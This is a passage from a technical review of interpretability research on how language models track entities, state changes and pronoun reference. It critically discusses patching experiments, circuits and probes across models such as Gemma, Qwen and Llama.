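| tea | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 2% |

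To fit the real weights for Gemma-2-2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched 150 prompts for each of the 8,000 combinations of three places in a list of 20. They averaged the model's probabilities for each combination and used 70 percent of the combinations for fitting. They then scored how closely the predicted probabilities matched the actual ones, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions.

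The next table gives this score for sentences such as "John performed rock music on the piano", depending on what the question asks for.

| Version of the formula | Person | Music | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
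| Positional only, on a single fact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every fact | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper's "95% agreement" is the full formula's average score of 0.95. This score measures how closely the averaged probabilities match, not how many individual answers the formula predicts. The paper compares it with 0.44 for a purely positional account, but that account puts all its probability on one fact. Letting the positional signal spread to neighbours alone raises the score to between 0.69 and 0.84, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms account for only part of the improvement.

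### Asking for the earlier participant

The scores for "person" and "instrument" differ because attention only looks back. In "Pete loves pie", the vector at "pie" can store Pete's identity as an address. If the question is "What does Pete love?", the model can find that address and copy "pie", which is the lexical mechanism. "Pete" comes before the pie and can't hold such an address, so "Who loves pie?" needs an additional step:

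1. While the model reads the list, "pie" receives a pointer to "Pete".
2. "Pie" in the question attends to "pie" in the list and copies the pointer.
3. The last token receives the pointer and uses it to find "Pete".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the second step by blocking attention. When the answer came earlier in its fact than the word in the question, they stopped that word from attending to its previous occurrence and to the token after it. Doing this in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6 percent. When the model could use the lexical mechanism, they blocked the question word's attention to every item in the list, in all layers, and accuracy was still 90 percent. (Without any blocking, it was about 98 percent.)

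A question about the participant named first depends on this longer route. That participant is the agent in an active sentence and the thing acted on in a passive one.

| Sentence | "Who saved the author?" | "Whom did the lawyer save?" |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author. | needs a direct pointer | lexical mechanism is enough |
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | lexical mechanism is enough | needs a direct pointer |

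A model with weak direct pointers should therefore have trouble with agents in active sentences and patients in passive ones. This pattern would distinguish it from a model that is simply bad at agents, which would have trouble with them in both kinds of sentence. Models may also differ in how much they depend on these pointers. Removing the reflexive term from the formula lowered the score for questions about the person from 0.95 to 0.69 in Gemma-2-2B, but only from 0.94 to 0.86 in Qwen2.5-7B.

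A model can do all of these tasks without tracking who acted. Each question gives one or more members of a fact, and the answer is the remaining one. The members are different kinds of thing, so the answer can't be a role-swap error. A model that only fetched the other participant in an event would answer both questions in the table correctly. But it would also answer "lawyer" to "Whom did the author save?", even though the lawyer saved the author. "Who did the saving?" is harder still, because it names neither participant and the pointer has only the verb to start from.

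### When the facts change

The facts in these lists stay the same, but in most stories events change them. If Ann gives her ale to Joe, the answer to "Who has the ale?" changes. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, introduced a widely used test of whether models track such changes. A text describes the contents of seven boxes, then lists up to 12 operations that put objects into boxes, remove them or move them. The model must then say what the boxes contain. Of the models Kim and Schuster tested (Flan-T5, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5), only GPT-3.5 models showed this ability. Later work, such as *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), reports accuracy by the number of operations on the box in question. If no operation affected that box, a model can copy the original description.

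Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, adapted the test to study a single swap. In their example, a rabbit is in Box R, a sock is in Box S and a toy is in Box T. The next sentence swaps the contents of R and S, and the question is what is in R.

A model could rebuild its whole record as soon as it reads the swap, so that R goes with the sock and S with the rabbit. Or it could leave the original record alone and use the swap only when a question asks about one of the two boxes. Oh and Demberg write this second option as a change of mark. If the three boxes have marks 0, 1 and 2, a swap of boxes i and j redirects a question about box k as follows:

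ρ(k) = j if k = i; i if k = j; k otherwise

For Box R, ρ(0) = 1, and the object with mark 1 is the sock.

Causal attention rules out part of the first option. The vectors at "rabbit" and "sock" come before the swap sentence, so nothing in it can alter them. A rebuilt record would have to be at the swap sentence or later.

Patching in Gemma-2-9B supported the second option. Information about the sock went directly from the word's first mention to the final token, while information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence. Oh and Demberg also patched the full stop after the swap, then asked about all three boxes. If the full stop contained a rebuilt record, the patch should have changed all three answers accordingly, but it had a clear effect for only one box. Patching the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect and worked for all three.

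They then used path patching to find the attention heads involved, and tested the resulting circuits on prompts they hadn't used in the search. Random sets of the same number of heads had an accuracy of 34 to 38 percent, about chance for three objects.

| Model | Heads in the circuit | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 of 672 | 100% | 89% |
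| Gemma-3-12B | 83 of 768 | 100% | 91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 71% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 99% | 84% |

One group of heads in the circuit seems to select the place from which the model retrieves the object, rather than carry the object itself. In Gemma-2-9B, Oh and Demberg gave these heads the attention pattern from a prompt whose answer was the first object. This raised the logit of "rabbit", the first object in the original prompt, by 6.79. In a control where the places stayed the same and only the objects differed, the new object's logit rose by just 0.26.

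How the heads compare marks is less certain. In Gemma-2-9B, changing the mark in their queries redirected their attention to the other pair in 47 percent of cases. Changing the keys to match reduced this to 12 percent, as expected if the heads match the mark in the query against the mark in the key. The effects were much smaller in Gemma-3-12B. In the two Llama models, changing the queries alone had little effect, and changing both queries and keys still redirected attention, although the two changes should have cancelled out. All four models may redirect the question locally, but only Gemma-2-9B shows clear evidence of matching marks.

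### What should go wrong after several exchanges

Oh and Demberg tested only one relevant swap, sometimes with an irrelevant one added. If a model never rebuilds its record, a second swap can require a second redirection that starts from the result of the first. The model also has to trace the swaps in reverse order. Suppose R and S exchange their contents, then S and T do. To find what is in T, the model has to go from T to S, then to R, where the text originally put the rabbit.

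| Box | Right answer | Model redirects only once | Model takes the swaps in the order of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | sock | sock | toy |
| S | toy | toy | rabbit |
| T | rabbit | sock | sock |

A model that redirects only once uses the latest swap involving the box and ignores what happened earlier to the box's partner in that swap. The model's answers are often right, so the fault would be easy to miss.

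*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) provides data to compare with this prediction. In one of its tasks, one person holds an apple, another holds a banana and a third holds nothing, and they make up to ten swaps. If every swap involves a random pair, we can calculate how often a model that redirects only once would be right.

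| Number of swaps | One redirection (calculated) | Llama 3 70B (measured) | Llama 3 70B with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 56% | 58% | 72% |
| 3 | 41% | 38% | 86% |
| 4 | 36% | 38% | 90% |

The match in the two middle columns is close, but it doesn't prove that the model redirects once. Each measured figure comes from only 50 sequences, and a model that solved some of the harder cases and guessed the rest could score about the same. The wrong answers would be better evidence, since a model that redirects once should name one particular object, unlike a guessing model, but Rezaee and colleagues report only accuracy.

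GPT-4o was right at least 90 percent of the time after any number of swaps. However, its answers grew longer with more swaps even when it wasn't asked for reasoning, which suggests it was writing out intermediate steps. A model that writes down who holds what after each swap needs only one redirection at a time.

Newer models have the same difficulty when they must answer without reasoning first. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) turned off reasoning in Gemma 4 26B and tested whether it could track objects through a series of swaps. Its tracking broke down from three swaps onward. It could still report the last swap, so it hadn't lost access to the text. Among 13 models that can run with or without reasoning, turning reasoning on increased the number of swaps that 12 could follow, and the median increase across all 13 was a factor of 4.6.

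One of Dai and Fan's results doesn't fit the local account well. In Gemma 4, they replaced the vectors at the last swap with vectors from a different series of swaps. This moved the model's answers towards the other series on 28 to 59 percent of questions, compared with 13 to 39 percent for a sham replacement. The effect is modest, but it suggests the vectors at the last swap contain some information about the overall state.

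Transformers can learn other methods. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained models specifically to predict where objects end up after a series of rearrangements. Some learned to combine neighbouring rearrangements, which takes far fewer sequential steps than following one object through all of them. Ordinary language model training may not favour this method enough for models to learn it.

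### Removals that apply everywhere

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied the original operations of putting, removing and moving. They trained probes on the final token in CodeLlama-13B. For objects mentioned in the text, probes predicting which box held the object were right less than 30 percent of the time. Probes predicting only whether the object was in the queried box were right nearly 90 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The box's earlier contents didn't become readable in earlier layers than its final contents, so the model seems to gather the information about the box when it is queried rather than work through the operations one by one.

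The model handles putting an object into a box much as it handles the original description. It uses a partly different set of heads, but they pass on the object's place through the same part of the vector. When an object is removed, the model instead attaches a "removed" tag to it, which later makes the object a less likely answer for any box. This causes no errors in the standard test, because each object is in only one box. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 prompts for each of three situations where the tag should cause errors. The percentages show how often the model wrongly left out the object.

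| Situation | Question | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. "Remove the hat from Box 0." | What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. "Remove the pill from Box 0." | What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| "Remove the peach in Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0." | What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

A similar fault could affect claims about people. After "The lawyer didn't sue the author, but the judge did", a tag on "author" could make the model less likely to name the author as the person the judge sued. This is speculation, since the experiment used only objects and boxes.

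Erasing the tag at the object's name in the "remove" sentence brought the object back in 66 percent of CodeLlama's failures in the first situation, 73 percent in the second, and only 24 percent in the third. In the third situation, the model also has to track that the peach was put back after it was removed, and erasing a tag doesn't provide the order of events.

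## How pronouns are tied to the right person

The questions in the experiments so far mostly named the people or things they were about. Ordinary text often uses a pronoun instead, and then the roles in an event depend on whom the pronoun refers to:

- Anna thanked Maria because she had helped.
- Anna thanked Maria because she had been helped.

Maria is the helper in both sentences, but "she" refers to Maria in the first and Anna in the second. A model that linked "she" to Anna in the first sentence would conclude that Anna helped Maria, which is a role-swap error even if the model handled the grammar of "had helped" correctly. Linguists call the link between two expressions for the same person coreference, and the earlier expression the antecedent.

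Gender doesn't help here because both people are women. The two sentences are also identical up to "she had", so a left-to-right model can't resolve "she" until it reaches "helped" or "been".

The first verb also affects the choice. After some verbs, people expect "because" to introduce something about the subject, and after others, about the object. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) found that models match this pattern only with some prompts. When the prompt offered two options, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed the human pattern, but an 8-billion-parameter one showed the reverse in one of two tasks.

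### Attention heads that link mentions

Researchers first looked for coreference inside transformers in attention patterns. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) treated each of BERT's attention heads as a simple classifier. For each mention of a person or thing, they checked whether the word the head attended to most was an antecedent of that mention. The table compares the best head with simpler methods.

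| Method | All mentions | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest other mention | 27% | 29% |
| Nearest mention with the same main word | 52% | 47% |
| Hand-written rules | 69% | 70% |
| Head 4 in layer 5 | 65% | 64% |

The head does much better than picking the nearest mention, even though BERT wasn't trained on coreference. But it gets about a third of the pronouns wrong, and the hand-written rules do slightly better by matching words, number and gender. A head could therefore reach 64 percent even if it couldn't choose between Anna and Maria, who match in number and gender. Clark and colleagues also cut the texts off at 128 tokens. They didn't intervene on the head, so its attention may not affect what BERT predicts.

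Other work on BERT found weaker links. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) cites evidence that attention weights are a poor guide to the antecedents of words like "himself". *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which the links faded when the antecedent was six to ten sentences away.

Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) added interventions in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*. They gave Qwen3-1.7B prompts such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", which "them" can complete. They patched in vectors from a version with "her bike" instead of "her sister", where "her" is the natural completion. Two heads in layer 23 attend to the people that the next pronoun will refer to, much like the name movers in the circuit for indirect objects. A head in layer 17 helps determine whether the two people form a group.

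A fourth head, in layer 13, attends from "he" to "John" and from "her" to "Mary". Dang and colleagues suggest that it maps pronouns to people, and they report that it accounts for about 25 percent of the difference in probability. However, they measured the probability of "them", so the interventions test whether the model refers to one person or two, not whether it picks the right person.

Many experiments on "he" and "she" don't require the model to choose between people. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses prompts such as "After the long meeting, Ronald said that", where the model only has to associate Ronald with "he". In *Beyond Components* (2025), swapping and amplifying the directions that carry gender reversed nearly all of a model's choices between "he" and "she". This is good evidence that those directions control gender, but it doesn't show how a model keeps two people apart.

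### Several people with different pronouns

Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, introduced a task that does require this. A text introduces someone with a pronoun, may then mention another person who uses a different one, and finally returns to the first person. One such text could be:

"The technician said that they had slept badly. The customer was cheerful because she had the day off. The technician explained that ___ had finished the repair."

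The right answer is "they". If the model fills in "she", the customer seems to have done the repair, so the wrong pronoun can change who did what. This task is the reverse of the one in the sentences about Anna and Maria, because the model starts with the person and has to supply the pronoun.

Two people who did the task were each right 99.8 percent of the time. Across the models tested, adding one sentence about another person lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Left-to-right models got worse as the number of such sentences rose. With five, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) was right 37 percent of the time, while guessing among the four pronouns would give 25 percent. MosaicBERT, which has attention in both directions and only 137 million parameters, was right 87 percent of the time. Even that figure may overstate the model's ability, since the right pronoun is always the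 first one in the text and a model could succeed by repeating it.

Gautam and colleagues sorted the errors by which wrong pronoun the model chose. A distraction error repeats the other person's pronoun, and a bias error uses the pronoun the model would choose for the occupation without context. These two types made up 74 to 93 percent of the errors that could be classified. In left-to-right models, the share of distraction errors rose to nearly 85 percent as the text grew longer. However, this classification can't show whether a model that answers "she" ever linked "they" to the technician.

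Training models to reason step by step makes them somewhat better at handling pronouns. Gautam (2026), in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, compared six models with versions trained on reasoning produced by DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy rose by a relative 31 percent across six datasets, but most of the models still did only slightly better than guessing when a text involved two people. Part of the gain came from following instructions better. The one model that could already follow instructions gained less on coreference and got worse on two of the pronoun fidelity datasets. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest current models may make far fewer errors.

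### Binding, recency and stereotype

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of these errors inside ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used the pronouns "he", "she" and "they", with at most one distracting sentence, and considered three mechanisms, each of which gives a different answer in the example above.

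| Mechanism | What determines the pronoun | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Group binding | the pronoun introduced with the technician | they |
| Recency | the last pronoun in the text | she |
| Stereotype | the pronoun the model prefers for technicians | he |

The stereotype answer is the pronoun a model picks without context, so it differs between models. OLMo-2-1B picks "he" for all 60 occupations in the data, including nurses, so its stereotype answer reflects a general preference for "he".

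To find the mechanisms, Trinley and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a form of activation patching that replaces only part of a vector. It learns a rotation R, which expresses the vector along new axes, and swaps the values on some of those axes between two runs:

h′ = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ⊙ R·h(base) + m ⊙ R·h(source)]

Here m is 1 for the axes to swap and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one. Suppose the base vector is (3, 1), the source vector is (1, 5), and the new axes are the sum and difference of a vector's two numbers (ignoring scale). The base has a sum of 4 and a difference of 2, and the source has a difference of −4. Swapping only the difference gives (0, 4), which keeps the base's sum but has the source's difference. Copying either of the source's original numbers into the base couldn't do this.

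Training adjusts the rotation and the number of axes to swap, to make the swap produce the pronoun that the mechanism predicts. The score is the share of new prompt pairs for which the swap produces that pronoun, and random answers would score about 0.33. Each of the three sets of 14,400 pairs was designed to isolate one mechanism by making the other two agree. The table gives each mechanism's score on its own set for the six smaller models, next to the models' ordinary accuracy.

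| Model | Accuracy, one person | Accuracy, two people | Binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 51% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 55% | 43% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 70% | 46% | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 71% | 64% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 80% | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 43% | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

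These scores don't measure how much a model relies on a mechanism when it answers normally. Gemma-2-9B is the most accurate of the six models with two people but has the lowest binding score, and Qwen2.5-7B has the highest binding score but is among the least accurate. The training searches for any part of the vector that can force a given pronoun, so it could succeed by finding where the model represents its upcoming answer, however the model arrived at it.

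Trinley and colleagues also tested each learned rotation on all three sets to see whether the mechanisms were distinct. The binding and stereotype rotations tended to score high or low together, while the recency rotation behaved differently. On the set meant to isolate binding, the binding rotation wasn't the best in any of the six models; recency was best in four and stereotype in two. This is reasonable evidence for a separate recency signal, but not for a separate binding signal.

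The prompts may be partly responsible. In the paper's examples, the source text mentions only one person and one pronoun, so the pronoun bound to the technician is also the most recent one. This makes it hard to separate binding from recency using information taken from that text.

### Adding up the three signals

As Gur-Arieh and colleagues did for facts in a list, Trinley and colleagues then fitted a formula that combines the mechanisms. It scores each pronoun a in a similar way:

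score(a) = w_G · 1{a = g} + w_R[r] · 1{a = r} + w_S[s] · 1{a = s}

The pronouns g, r and s are the ones given by binding, recency and stereotype, respectively, and the weights w set how much each one counts. The researchers fitted the weights to patched runs of all ten models. The similarity between the formula's probabilities and the models' actual probabilities ranged from 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 means identical.

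The paper reports that the three mechanisms explain 91 to 99.5 percent of the models' behaviour. This figure measures the similarity between predicted and actual pronoun probabilities (one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence), not a share of answers, and it is high even for poor predictions. If a model gives "she" a probability of 50 percent, "they" 30 percent and "he" 20 percent, a formula that always predicts a third for each scores about 0.98. The measure is more informative when a model strongly favours one pronoun. In Qwen2.5-7B, similarity fell from 0.915 to 0.700 when the formula included only binding.

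Removing binding from the formula changed the similarity by at most 0.024 in any model and sometimes improved it. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype and that binding contributes little.

The models' accuracy doesn't fit this conclusion well. With two people, the most recent pronoun is always wrong. When the right answer is "they", the stereotype is also always wrong in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-72B, because neither model prefers "they" for any occupation. Yet the two models answered these cases correctly 81 and 84 percent of the time. They did about as well on "he" and "she", so they weren't just favouring "they". Some other signal must have supplied the technician's pronoun, which could have been binding or a preference for the first pronoun in the text.

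### A missing link or an outvoted one

A wrong pronoun can have at least two causes. The model may never have linked "they" to the technician, or it may have made the link but given more weight to a shortcut. The formula shows how to tell these apart. In this example, with invented weights, recency has a weight of 2, stereotype has a weight of 1, and binding has a weight of 1.5 if the model has linked "they" to the technician and 0 if it hasn't.

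| Intervention | Link made but outvoted | No link |
|---|---|---|
| None | she (51%) | she (67%) |
| Remove the recency signal | they (55%) | he (58%) |
| Remove the stereotype signal | she (57%) | she (79%) |
| Change the binding signal from "they" to "he" | he (59%) | she (67%) |

Both models make the same distraction error, but removing the effect of recency corrects the answer only in the model that linked the pronoun to the right person. The other model then gives the stereotyped answer. Changing the binding signal also has an effect only if the model made this link. A bias error can also occur with or without the link, but in that case the shortcut to remove is the stereotype.

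Trinley and colleagues don't separate the two causes. Their weights describe averages over many prompts, and they didn't check whether the right link was present when a model answered wrongly. They attribute the errors to competition between mechanisms, which suggests that the right link was present but overridden. Their experiments don't show how many of the errors happened this way.

Trinley and colleagues' closest evidence comes from switching off attention heads. In OLMo-2-1B, removing 11 heads that seemed to retrieve the technician's pronoun lowered accuracy from 94 to 16 percent, while removing random heads lowered it by only 7 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a single head that seemed to copy recent pronouns raised accuracy from 46 to 90 percent. They interpret the second result as a switch from choosing the most recent pronoun to choosing the one linked to the right person. But their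 example prompt mentions the customer first and the technician second, so the most recent pronoun is also the right one. Removing a head that copies recent pronouns should then lower accuracy, so this head may be doing something else.

In a left-to-right model, later text can't alter earlier vectors. If the model stores a link between the technician and a pronoun in the sentence about the technician, later distracting text can't erase it, and any later error must come from retrieving or weighing it. Llama-3.1-70B was right 90 percent of the time with one person and 49 percent with two. With one person, the right pronoun is the only one in the text, so the model could have repeated it without linking it to anyone. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the model made the link and then used a shortcut instead.

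Removing a shortcut cleanly is also difficult. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, switched off 50 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that contributed to gender stereotypes. The average probability of a stereotyped answer fell from 68 to 47 percent, but the probability of the right answer for words with a definite gender, such as "woman", also fell, from 91 to 80 percent. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, removed narrower features from Gemma-2-9B. The model recognised the gender of names as well as before, but their measure of bias about professions fell by only 6 percent. If an intervention on stereotypes fails to produce the right pronoun, it may have been too weak or may also have damaged the link between the pronoun and the person.

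A better set of texts would put the technician between two other people, such as a customer who uses "she" and a manager who uses "he". The technician's "they" would be neither the first pronoun nor the last, and it wouldn't match the stereotype in models that associate technicians with "he". A right answer would therefore be good evidence that the model links "they" to the technician. When the model answers wrongly, researchers could remove the recency signal and check whether it then answers "they".

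## When one word must carry two events

People who read "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks" can easily tell that Bob prepares drinks, but many language models get it wrong. In each sentence, two verbs share the object at the end, a construction linguists call right node raising. Kimura's *Movement and Islands in Right Node Raising* gives the example "Bill bought, and Mary sold, a book about mathematics".

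In the first sentence about Alice and Bob, "food" is the patient of two events with different agents. The second sentence has the same people and verbs, so a record of which words occur together can't show who prepares what. A model that answers "food" when asked what Bob prepares attributes Alice's action to Bob. It is wrong about who did what, but this isn't a role-swap error, because food is still the thing being prepared.

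In most binding experiments so far, each word belonged to a single fact. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied whether one token can hold information about two entities, and whether the model uses that information.

### Reading two people from one full stop

The researchers started with 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters, with four sentences per character. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as "patient" or "brave". They then recorded the residual stream of Qwen3-32B at the full stops, in layer 45 of 64.

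An ordinary linear probe gives one answer per vector. Their multi-slot probe gives a separate answer for each person described so far. It has several linear classifiers, called slots, which all predict traits, and one router for each person, which sets how much each slot counts. For the vector h(t) at full stop t, the prediction for person e takes three steps:

α(e,t) = softmax(R(e) · h(t))

z(k,t) = W(k) · h(t)

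p(e,t) = softmax(Σₖ αₖ(e,t) · z(k,t))

The router R(e) produces weights α that add up to 1. Each slot k has its own matrix W(k), which gives every trait a score. The probe averages the slots' scores, weighted by α, and converts the result into probabilities. Training adjusts the slots and routers together, without specifying what any slot is for.

This example uses invented numbers. The text is "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", and the probe reads the vector at the second full stop.

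| | Score for "tall" | Score for "cool" |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Slot 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Alice (10% slot 1, 90% slot 2) | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Bob (90% slot 1, 10% slot 2) | 0.3 | 3.6 |

The probe gives "tall" a 91 percent probability for Alice and "cool" a 96 percent probability for Bob, although both answers come from the same vector.

With four slots, the real probe was almost perfect on the person being described and did well on the person just before. Accuracy dropped for people further back, except for the first person in the list, whose trait stayed readable deep into the text. Overall accuracy was 56 percent, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. The average is low because 84 of the 144 combinations of a person and a full stop in each prompt involve someone further back than the previous person.

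One slot specialised in the current entity and another in the prior entity, wherever those entities appeared in the list. The two slots' weights had a correlation of only 0.11, so the slots read from nearly orthogonal directions. Bogdan and Lindsey also compared how similar the traits were to one another within each slot. The two patterns of similarity had a correlation of 0.34, which suggests that the prior-entity slot isn't just a rotated copy of the current-entity slot.

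The same two slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, along with another slot that specialised in earlier characters described by the same speaker. In Llama-3.3-70B, a second slot also raised the probe's accuracy from 30 to 47 percent. Part of that rise is automatic, because a probe with one slot must give the same answer for every character.

This arrangement can mislead researchers who label a model's features by looking at the text where each feature is most active. As Bogdan and Lindsey point out, a feature that is active on Bob's tokens may represent something about the person mentioned before him.

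*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) found a similar overlap with colours. At one entity's token, a probe could read a second entity's colours almost as well as the entity's own. The advantage for the entity's own colours was 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model, and it disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. The paper concludes that models retrieve a binding from the source when a question requires it, instead of keeping it in a lasting slot.

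### Four interventions

To find out whether Qwen3-32B uses the prior-entity slot, Bogdan and Lindsey ran four experiments with 200 prompts each. The prompts listed six people in lines such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave." In each experiment, they changed either the current-entity information on Alice's tokens or the prior-entity information on Bob's.

| Question | Effect of changing Alice's tokens | Effect of changing Bob's tokens |
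|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | large | clear |
| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | inconclusive | clear |
| Is anyone tall? | clear | almost none |
| What is the tall character's name? | clear | none |

When the question was who came after Alice, the source prompt swapped Alice and Carol, which made David the right answer instead of Bob. The researchers copied the activations for Bob's and David's sentences from that prompt into the original. The wording of those sentences is identical in both prompts, and only the person before each one differs. The patch still moved the model's answer from Bob towards David. Patching only the keys had more effect than patching only the values, as expected if attention heads match on a token marked "the previous person is Alice". This mechanism resembles an induction head, except that it works on whole entities instead of repeated tokens.

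The experiment on opposite traits used steering. Patching in Bob's tokens from a list where Alice really was Bob's opposite could also have carried over a finished judgement that the two conflict. The researchers instead averaged the vectors at trait words whose preceding person had a given trait, using 1,000 lists, and added this contrast at the word "cool":

Δ = 0.1 × (v_prior(uncool) − v_prior(tall))

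The steering adds "the previous person is uncool" and removes "the previous person is tall". Applying it to the inputs of the MLP layers made the model more likely to report a conflict, and steering the opposite way made it less likely. Applying it to the keys and values had no such effect. The MLP layers therefore seem to compare the two people's traits at Bob's token. The matching test on Alice's token was inconclusive because steering in either direction raised the score for "yes", which suggests that the steering damaged the model.

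The other two questions produced a different result. For the question of whether anyone was tall, Alice was tall only in the source prompt. Patching her tokens into the original prompt made the model answer "yes". Patching Bob's tokens had almost no effect, even though a probe can read Alice's trait from them. For the question about the tall character's name, the source prompt swapped the traits of Alice and Carol. Patching those two people's tokens changed the answer from Alice to Carol, while patching the tokens of the people after them had no effect.

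Bogdan and Lindsey conclude that the prior-entity slot supports questions about how neighbours relate but not questions about individuals. The experiment on names is the weaker evidence for this. Alice's own tokens still contained the original answer, so the model could have ignored Bob's tokens even if it would use them when Alice's lacked the answer. Damaging Alice's tokens before patching Bob's would test this possibility.

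The experiments also differ in what the model has to find. "Who came after Alice?" depends on the previous person's name, while both questions about individuals depend on the previous person's trait. Attention heads might be able to search for a previous name but not a previous trait. The MLP result doesn't settle this, because MLP layers don't search other tokens. A better test would be to ask who came after the tall character and patch only the trait information on the following person's tokens.

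Information that a probe finds is sometimes much easier for a model to use. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, probed the last token of a question about one of several pairs. When they steered that token's vector towards the probe's answer, accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models. At that token, the model has already processed the question and is about to answer, whereas Bob's tokens come before the question and concern a different person.

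### Two subjects and one object

Bogdan and Lindsey expected sentences like the one about Alice and Bob to make a model store two bindings on one token, which they could then study. The open-weight models available to them couldn't answer the questions reliably, so the experiment became a test of behaviour.

They wrote 100 pairs of sentences and four questions about each pair, making 400 prompts. They posed each question by starting the model's answer with words such as "Alice is the one who prepares" and checking which object came next. Developers call this a prefill. They discarded answers that named neither object, but every model they report named one of the two at least 79 percent of the time.

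Two control conditions contained the same facts:

- The separated condition gave each event its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."
- The flipped condition put the object first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob." The model can then store one event at "Alice" and the other at "Bob".

Most models were nearly perfect in the separated condition, and they did much better in the flipped condition than on the original sentences. On the originals, Qwen3-32B scored barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B did better but were often wrong. Only Qwen3-32B's results support the abstract's description of open-weight models in general as near chance. The paper also lists GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.5 among the models that struggle. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did best, and within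 each family the stronger model scored higher.

A model can score 75 percent without being able to do the task. Suppose it links each object only to the nearer event, so that "food" goes with "Bob consumes" and "drinks" with "Alice consumes". It then gets both questions about consuming right, and guessing on the other two brings its score to 75 percent on average. The table shows what several strategies would score.

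| What the model links to each object | Questions about consuming | Questions about preparing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The nearer event, with guesses otherwise | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| The nearer event, otherwise any object linked to the same person | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Only the words in the same sentence | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the third row, the model answers "drinks" when asked what Alice prepares, because that is the only object linked to her. A model that has recorded half of the facts correctly can therefore average near 50 percent. Bogdan and Lindsey found that accuracy differed clearly between the four questions and was consistently lower on one of them, so the models weren't guessing on every question.

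### Is the limit in the token?

The separated control sentences have the same people, verbs, objects and number of facts as the originals, so none of these can explain why the originals are harder. The number of facts is also small, since the sentences about Alice and Bob contain only four events. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many pairs a model can hold in a whole context before its recall falls halfway to chance, and found a median of 16 for the twelve more recently designed models it tested.

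The difficulty could still come from the syntax. In right node raising, the model reaches "Bob" while "prepares" still lacks an object, and it must supply the object later. The flipped condition removes both this problem and the need for two bindings on one token. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that models generally do worse on difficult structures than on matched simpler sentences, though the weakest models do badly on both and the strongest do well on both. The strongest models' success on right node raising would fit that pattern even if storage on a single token were irrelevant.

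A closer control would be "It is food that Alice prepares and Bob consumes." The verbs are still active and the people appear in the same order, but each event is complete once its verb appears. If models failed on this sentence too, the shared object word would be a less likely cause.

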